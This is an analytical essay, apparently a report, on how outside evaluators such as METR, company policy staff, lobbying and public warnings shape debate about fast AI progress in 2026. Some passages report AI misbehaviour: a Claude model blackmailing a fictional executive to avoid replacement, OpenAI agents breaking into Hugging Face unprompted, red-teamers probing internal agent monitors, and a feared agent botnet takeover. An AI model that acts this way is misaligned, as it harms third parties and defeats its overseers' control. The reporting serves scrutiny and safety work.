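Readers had lost much less to earlier redactions. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of it had affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise stated that, except where noted, METR had left out nothing important to its conclusions. It is much harder for an evaluator to explain why a company is speeding up without revealing how it does research than to show that a model cheats without revealing how the company built it.

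A public authority could see the full version without publishing it. thezvi wants the US Congress to obtain it by subpoena, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. A second group of experts with the same access could also test METR's interpretation while keeping Anthropic's methods secret.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also checks the arguments that Anthropic makes in its risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR published its review on 8 May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

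METR found that Anthropic's staff survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a counting mistake. Anthropic's summary had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR's own study found that roughly this was happening at Anthropic.

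METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. By May, however, METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important area of research.

Such work also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February argument did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, a month before METR published its findings.

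METR's review of the August report came out on 5 November, the same day as its study of acceleration. METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported. The private numbers implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's public claim of "less than a factor of 2" was true of the 1.97 figure, but it would also have been true of 1.2, so readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to its threshold. With margins of error as wide as METR's, nobody could be confident that a figure of 1.97 put the true value below that threshold. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Claude models showed "early signs" of speeding up research, which fairly summarized the public report but understated a near-doubling.

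In its review, METR called it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it already had. Part of the difference is that the review covered models as of mid-July, while Cotra was looking at evidence up to October.

### Who pays, who grants access and who can cut the text

METR accepts free access and tokens from the companies it evaluates, but no payment. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If the companies stopped providing tokens, METR could use donations to buy them, which would be expensive, but it would have no substitute for the companies' internal data.

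METR marks each evaluation or review on its research page as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Only three of the 22 listed had no company involvement, and all three covered publicly downloadable Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. METR has more freedom with these models, but it knows much less about the companies behind them.

A company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the evaluator back, which could make evaluators more cautious even if nobody threatens them. METR's recent work shows no obvious signs of such caution. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in March and again in May, and Anthropic still gave it 11 weeks of access from August. However, companies that never invite METR avoid such criticism, so the public learns most about the companies that are already the most willing to share information.

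The companies can also affect what readers believe by controlling which evidence is disclosed. For the pilot study of the four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore approve reassuring evidence and hold back the rest. METR's main protection against this is its right to tell readers when its conclusions depend on something they can't see.

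McCandlish leads much of Anthropic's safety work and, as Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the two people who decide whether the company has met its thresholds. This makes him well qualified to judge which details would be dangerous to publish. But he is also defending the redaction of evidence that would let outsiders check a decision he helps make.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its own test results. It is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on donors, but it too needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release.

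Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit what they share, because an evaluator that holds several competitors' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

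In his September call for a slowdown, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable candidate. Anthropic committed to doing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's.

McCandlish wrote that METR's study of acceleration had begun well before this commitment and was separate from it, though he thought the study showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea. An evaluator with an employee's access could search the company's records without waiting for two researchers to collect them, and might notice something nobody had thought to ask for. The public would benefit less if the company could still remove the evidence from what the evaluator wrote.

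METR has already done shorter projects of this kind. In March, it reported that one of its employees had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. In October, after the pledges, it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. Attacks like these test whether a monitoring system can be evaded, which Anthropic's count of blocked actions doesn't measure.

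A three-week visit is still far from a permanent role inside a company. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report from an evaluator in such a role.

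## What company policy staff do

Policy staff at a large AI developer write reports and essays, brief officials, work out the company's position on bills, testify to legislatures and talk to journalists. At Anthropic, they help decide what the company measures, what it publishes and what officials hear about it. They work there all year, whereas METR's reviewers spent 11 weeks studying the company's data.

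### Research, advocacy and lobbying

Researchers should answer a question even if the answer embarrasses whoever paid for the work. Advocacy means arguing publicly for a policy. Lobbying means contacting officials to influence particular laws or decisions, and American companies must report their spending on it every quarter. Readers of a company's report on AI and jobs need to know which kind of work it is, because researchers are expected to include awkward results and lobbyists are not.

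Anthropic formally splits these jobs between two groups. In March 2026 it moved three research teams into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. Its Public Policy team covers subjects on which the company already has a position, and Anthropic lists model safety, export controls and electricity prices among them. Sarah Heck, who previously worked at the White House National Security Council, leads the policy team.

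Research and advocacy are less separate in practice, because a company can produce a measurement for research, cite it in testimony and then use it in a lobbying meeting. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has worked on both for most of his career.

### Jack Clark and the case for measuring AI

Clark covered supercomputers and neural networks as a technology journalist for publications including The Register and BusinessWeek. He then became policy director of OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He still writes Import AI, a newsletter about new AI research, which lets him reach more than 100,000 readers a week without going through a reporter. He also sits on the steering committee of Stanford's AI Index, which he used to co-direct, so he helps choose what a supposedly neutral survey covers.

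While Clark was at OpenAI, the company published an early example of measurement with a policy purpose. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in under six years. They argued that this trend might well continue and that people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day, but cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

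Growth continued, but more slowly. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated that computing power doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, which is a similar rate. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months gives a 200,000-fold increase, while doubling every six months gives a 1,000-fold increase. The 2018 trend line relied on a small number of record-setting systems and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used far more computing power than almost anything else at the time. Amodei and Hernandez were right that computing power would keep growing quickly, but plans based on their rate would have greatly overestimated the growth.

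Clark next proposed that governments do this work themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), he and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, argued that officials knew too little about AI to govern it and should track it continuously, as they do inflation or road traffic. They cited a US government agency that had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They predicted that if governments didn't build the capacity to monitor AI, companies would pay for measurement that served "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests".

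That prediction has partly come true. Britain now has the AI Security Institute, but companies produce most of the evidence about their own research, and Clark runs one of the units that produce it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to have access only to company information that an ordinary customer could see. That limitation is much more obvious now, because a government that followed their advice in 2026 would have seen none of the unreleased models or internal records that convinced METR that Anthropic was accelerating.

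### Testifying to Congress

On 25 June 2025, Clark testified before the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that "powerful AI" could become possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. He described such AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that is memorable but hard to test.

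Clark supported his case with Anthropic's tests of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He told the committee that R1 was about six months behind the best American models when it came out. An updated version refused four of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, compared with 12 or 13 for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. He also described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He added that the situation was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in the real world.

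He then asked for several things:

- stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China;
- money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to test models for dangers;
- faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, including direct purchases from AI companies and approval of whole families of models instead of each new version;
- an AI assistant for every government worker.

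The first request would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the last two would help it sell to the government. Anthropic had also designed the tests, run them on a competitor and kept the questions private, so the committee could not check the results. The results could still be right, and testers have good reason to keep such questions private. The request for federal testing also counts in Clark's favour, because it would let officials check whether companies like his were telling them the truth.

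Policy staff work on hearings before and after they testify. Clark gave an interview for Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) before he testified. In September he sent the committee written answers to members' further questions, including one about norms for military AI (*Questions for the Record*, 2025). In December another Anthropic official, Tarun Chhabra, argued for chip controls to the Senate. Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

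### Essays and interviews

In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark compared AI systems to mysterious creatures and said he was afraid of where the technology was going. He also told readers to force companies like his to share their data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering.

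In interviews, Clark speaks as a researcher, an advocate and a businessman, sometimes within a few minutes. In June 2026 he told the magazine Reason, in Gillespie's *Anthropic Co-Founder* (2026), that anyone could now have an expert teacher for free, and a really good one for $20 a month. He also said that Anthropic had helped the makers of Ozempic cut one part of their clinical-trial work from about two months to a week. In September he discussed warning signs and how companies should reduce the risks, in Inskeep and Al-Waheidi's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). Anthropic had also cited a collective action problem when it rewrote its safety policy in February.

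He may well believe all of it, since a technology can be both useful and dangerous. But a listener should give less weight to his account of what Anthropic's products do for customers than to an admission that harms the company's interests.

### The Anthropic Institute

The Anthropic Institute is part of Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) called it a business unit, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* said it started with around 30 people. Clark leads it as Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit. Its three original teams are the Frontier Red Team, which looks for the most dangerous things models can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use them; and Economic Research.

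Some of the first recruits were established academics. Anton Korinek, an economist, came on leave from the University of Virginia. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, came to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Zoë Hitzig had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Anthropic also planned to hire a small analytical staff to synthesize the research and present it to the public, so the people who write up the Institute's findings are company employees.

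The Institute's main advantage is access to information that only AI developers have. Anthropic promises that the Institute will report candidly on what it learns, but the founding announcement describes no separate board, no outside funding and no right to publish over the company's objections. Researchers who can return to a university post have some protection because they can resign more easily if the company blocks a paper, but readers might not find out that it was blocked.

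The Institute also began with an opinion on one of the main questions it studies. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that one of its "core convictions" was that AI development was accelerating. METR later found strong evidence that development was accelerating at Anthropic, so the conviction was reasonable. Even so, an employee who published a forecast of a slowdown would be contradicting the company's stated beliefs.

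Anthropic says its Societal Impacts team also uses what it learns to improve the company's models and products. Hitzig's job is to connect economic research with model training. This gives the company a practical reason to want accurate results, at least for internal use.

### The Economic Index

In February 2025, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for at work. The reports are for economists and policymakers, who would otherwise rely mostly on surveys, and come with data they can analyze themselves.

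For the first report, Anthropic used about a million conversations with Claude. An automated system matched each one to a task in the O\*NET database of occupations without showing the conversations to staff. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up about 37% of the conversations. The system also classified people as working with Claude on a task in 57% of conversations and handing it over in 43%. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Later editions added comparisons between countries and data on businesses that build Claude into their own software.

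The Index can show that people have started to use Claude for a new kind of task long before the change appears in official employment figures. It is much less useful for predicting how many jobs AI will replace. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so its users are not typical of all workers or even of all AI users. A conversation about a legal contract might come from a lawyer, a student or someone who can't afford a lawyer. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the answer. As with the R&D Automation Index, an AI model does the classifying.

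### OpenAI's economists and the people who left

OpenAI has also employed people to study how AI will affect society, and has publicly disagreed with some of them. Miles Brundage led its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When he left in October 2024, he said that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its economic researchers under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji (Fortune, 2024). Brundage wanted more freedom to work on industry-wide problems. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI developers.

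Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this.

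OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded in a memo, which Futurism's *Closed Book* also covered. He argued that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world and was not just a research institution. A company can work on solutions and still publish the finding that made them necessary, though Kwon's description of its responsibilities is fair. All the published accounts rely on one magazine report, which drew largely on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI held back. Cunningham's message is better evidence because he was on the team, but it gives only his side.

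OpenAI still employs economic researchers. According to OpenAI, it also brings in academics, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, as part-time "economists in residence" who lead their own projects and advise the team. Cunningham now works for METR on time horizons and models of recursive self-improvement, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. Moves like his benefit outsiders because he knows how a developer's research team works and his pay no longer depends on one.

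Google DeepMind has supported outside work on measuring AI progress, for example by funding the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its policy work is harder to separate from that of its parent company, Google, which reports its federal lobbying as a single figure. Meta's spending on political influence is more visible than any research it does on the pace of AI. In 2025 it set up its own super PAC to support state politicians who were friendly to AI. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

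### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The companies at the centre of the debate about AI risk spent less. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

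However, AI developers' spending on lobbying is rising quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, put the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, but the three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods but doesn't show how they would add $1.7 million, so the figures in the individual filings are safer to use.

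The companies also have to list the subjects they lobbied on. Anthropic's list included chip exports, children's safety online and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity tests for advanced models and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Competitors might need that protection to coordinate a slowdown legally, but it could also shelter them from ordinary competition. The lists don't show which version of a bill a company wanted, which matters much more than how much it spent.

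### Two sides in the midterm elections

Much larger sums went into the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. It wants light federal regulation. Public First started a few months later to oppose the network, and its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported the results shortly after the vote.

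| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher success rate isn't evidence of more influence. Some of these candidates had said little about AI. It also spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

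Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the June primary for a seat in Manhattan. This was a victory for Leading the Future, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given the group $25 million, withdrew a second $25 million he had promised. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that both networks then became more cautious. Its analysis of federal records found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

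The election figures show that the network that wanted stricter rules outspent its rival. This contradicts the head of one campaign group, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network. Anthropic (2026) says the group can use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) wrongly describes the recipients as candidates. But restricted money can still help a campaign indirectly by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First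 Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift was nearly a quarter of that.

Anthropic also has a more conventional political action committee. AnthroPAC, formed in April, gives to candidates from both parties and is funded by voluntary staff contributions of up to $5,000 per person a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Amodei alone gave Public First as much as 200 employees could give AnthroPAC in a year.

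## How a public warning is argued

Most lobbying happens in private, but AI companies also argue their case in public launch announcements, reports and essays. A typical warning starts with a measured trend and extends it into the future. The author then describes a harm that would follow, asks governments or competitors to act, and sometimes promises action by the company itself. Each part needs its own support, because a company can measure a trend well and still have little evidence for the harm. It can also ask a lot of others while promising little itself.

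### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing convincingly for several paragraphs. It had set records on seven of eight standard tests of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It also asked governments to track AI's abilities and effects more systematically. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director when it announced GPT-2, proposed this again in 2021.

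OpenAI was more tentative about withholding the full GPT-2 model in 2019 than the decision's later reputation suggests. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected others to be able to reproduce the model. Two graduate students did so that August with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public.

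The test scores showed that GPT-2 wrote unusually well for a computer, but not that propagandists would want it or that it would be cheaper for them than paying people to write. The lack of misuse doesn't prove that the caution was pointless, since the delay may have helped. But many people concluded that OpenAI had called a harmless model too dangerous to release. Clark and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, later went to Anthropic, and that suspicion now extends to the company. In November 2026, Tech Trenches summed up Amodei's latest essay with "I have heard this song since 2019."

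### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in the project's first weeks, and that patching them had become the bottleneck.

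A software maintainer can confirm a flaw by reproducing it, but nobody in 2019 could confirm the prediction that GPT-2 would flood the internet with propaganda. However, most of the flaws were unpatched when Anthropic made its announcement, so it couldn't safely publish the details.

Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The tests supported Anthropic's claim about the model's skill, but they couldn't show how much damage an attacker would do with it.

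Anthropic also gave up more by withholding Mythos Preview than OpenAI did by withholding GPT-2, which it wasn't selling. Amodei later wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that a company believes its own warning, though the warning could still be wrong.

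### Extending the trend

Unlike its claims about Mythos Preview, an existing model, Anthropic's broader warnings in 2026 were about future models. Its June report, *When AI builds itself*, extended METR's time-horizon trend to suggest that AI could take on tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks.

The arithmetic works if a 50% success rate is good enough. At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubles every four months, it reaches 80 hours, or two working weeks, in January 2027. At 80% success, the model's horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, and the same growth would bring it to 80 hours in early 2028, about 13 months after the 50% horizon gets there. A government deciding how quickly to act would want to know which success rate the forecast assumes.

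Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall because current trends level off or because chips and electricity run short. It could keep compounding while people still choose the research directions, which is where Anthropic thinks AI is heading. Or AI could reach full recursive self-improvement and build its successors at a pace limited mainly by computing power.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because everything it can measure has followed the same curve without bending. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because growth can slow soon after a period in which no slowdown is visible. Suppose the time horizon follows an S-curve with a hypothetical ceiling and starts out doubling every four months. At a tenth of its ceiling, it would still be doubling every 4.4 months, a difference too small to see in METR's data. Thirteen months later, it would be at half its ceiling,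 and its percentage growth rate would be about half what it was at the start.

Anthropic expects that if progress keeps compounding, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Amdahl's law makes the higher figure, a thousandfold gain, hard to reach. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep doing that part at their current speed, the total gain is limited to about 11-fold if the share is 9%, and 100-fold if it is 1%. A thousandfold gain would require people to do no more than 0.1% of the work. Some organisations may need much less direction than an AI laboratory, but Anthropic doesn't show that they do.

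Anthropic also answers the objection that choosing the right problems matters most in research. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

This is a good reason to expect faster research, but not full recursive self-improvement, because a model that never learns to choose problems can't run a research programme alone. To make the case for full self-improvement, Anthropic further argues that judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The direct evidence is limited because it comes mainly from the 129 moments when researchers had gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce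 such judgement.

Other warnings rely less on measurement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) based his warning on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. He wrote that they predict exponential growth in "general cognitive capabilities", and that another year or two of this would probably bring his "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The 2020 paper he links to, which he co-wrote, reports a narrower result, that a model's error in predicting text falls by about 11% when training uses ten times as much computing power. No formula converts prediction error into general cognitive capabilities, so Amodei's timeline is mainly a judgement based on watching many models improve.

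In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and linked to company posts instead of giving a figure. METR later confirmed that Anthropic had sped up, but dated the change to around October 2025. METR also saw signs of a further increase in recent months, so Amodei may have been right about the summer too, though the public had little way of knowing that in September.

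The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July started their argument from the claim that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, according to the text in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They see more of the research than almost anyone else, so their opinion is worth hearing, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check a benchmark score.

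### From a trend to a harm

Cyberattacks are the harm with the strongest evidence. Models demonstrably find and exploit real security flaws, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei gave that incident as his second reason for slowing down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

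Investigators documented the attack in detail, and Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Extrapolating from these incidents to a danger to the entire internet is a judgement. It assumes that agents' behaviour won't improve much as their abilities grow, and that defenders won't keep up even though they can use strong models too. Amodei deserves credit for dating the danger to between March and September 2027. But he wrote only that a swarm "could" be capable of such harm by then, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if none occurred.

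The evidence is weaker for other harms, and Amodei words his claims about them more tentatively in his June essay. He called the risks to cybersecurity "very real", but wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

A warning about loss of control through recursive self-improvement is the hardest to support. In its June report, Anthropic suggested that today's rare misbehaviour could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. It also suggested that the models might find safety methods that people had missed. Nobody has yet observed a model building its successor without human involvement, so there is no data on which outcome is more likely, and Anthropic calls this one of the things it is least certain about. The trend in capabilities doesn't show how probable the danger is, though one can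 reasonably want precautions without knowing that.

Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on what researchers would do with the extra time. He thinks that pausing in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 is convincing, but his claim about the extra year or two is a forecast of how quickly safety researchers will solve problems they don't yet fully understand.

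### What the authors ask for and what they promise

The open letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

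OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. The table compares the letter and OpenAI's statement with Anthropic's June report and the essays Amodei published in June, September and November 2026.

| Text | Main evidence | Request | Promise |
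|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI builds itself* (June) | METR's time horizons, Anthropic's internal figures | Governments, researchers and other companies should help create an option to slow down or pause | Research on how to verify a slowdown; Anthropic "would" expect to join a verified one |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) | Scaling laws, Mythos Preview's cyber findings | Congress should require outside testing and let the government block dangerous releases | "Substantial financial backing" for the proposals |
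| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Companies' own beliefs about automated research | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing | None by the signatories |
| OpenAI's endorsement (July) | A possible future acceleration | The US government should lead the work | A hope to contribute |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) | Faster progress, the Hugging Face attack | Companies should coordinate with government support; democracies should negotiate with authoritarian states | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic |
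| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November) | AI's growing abilities and the speed of progress | Congress should pass a law based on five principles, including speed limits | A delayed training run and a 14-day wait before new models do capabilities research |

The promise in the June report is the easiest to keep, because Anthropic has to act only if every developer at or near the frontier verifiably slows down. The company itself says this is unlikely soon, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Tech Trenches called the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is harsh, since Anthropic also promised to work on the missing verification systems, but the pledge alone didn't slow AI development.

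Amodei's September commitment to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic did not depend on anyone else. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Infobae also pointed out that this scrutiny would not itself slow Anthropic down, and that every step that would slow it down depended on others.

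By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and had delayed a training run on its own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed the access but wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, less than a quarter as long. A company in a close race has an obvious reason to refuse a longer wait unless its competitors must wait too, which is also the best argument for making it law.

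Critics have compared such promises with the rest of Anthropic's behaviour. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. The list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied with his own list of costly choices, including delaying Mythos, putting strict filters on biology questions, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, since Anthropic has given up revenue for safety and is also preparing to build much more powerful models.

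A limit on the speed of AI development would be hard to verify even if governments agreed on one. Amodei compared his idea to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column also sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and using chip controls to widen its lead over China. It describes a model of a two-country race in which a leader that pauses may give the other country a chance to catch up. The way out is for the trailing country to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't achieve that.

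OpenAI's leaders moved closer to Amodei's position during the year. After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, he agreed that pacing was necessary and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

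In November, OpenAI went further and proposed a metric. It published how much its models' perplexity had improved over time, measured after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

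A perplexity limit is much easier to define than a rate of self-improvement, if every company uses the same text and counts it the same way. But it doesn't cover what a model learns after pretraining. Models learn to reason and to work for hours mainly through later training, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

### What the headlines changed

In its June report, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, but it did not call for a pause now. In the same passage, it warned that a slowdown that merely let the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

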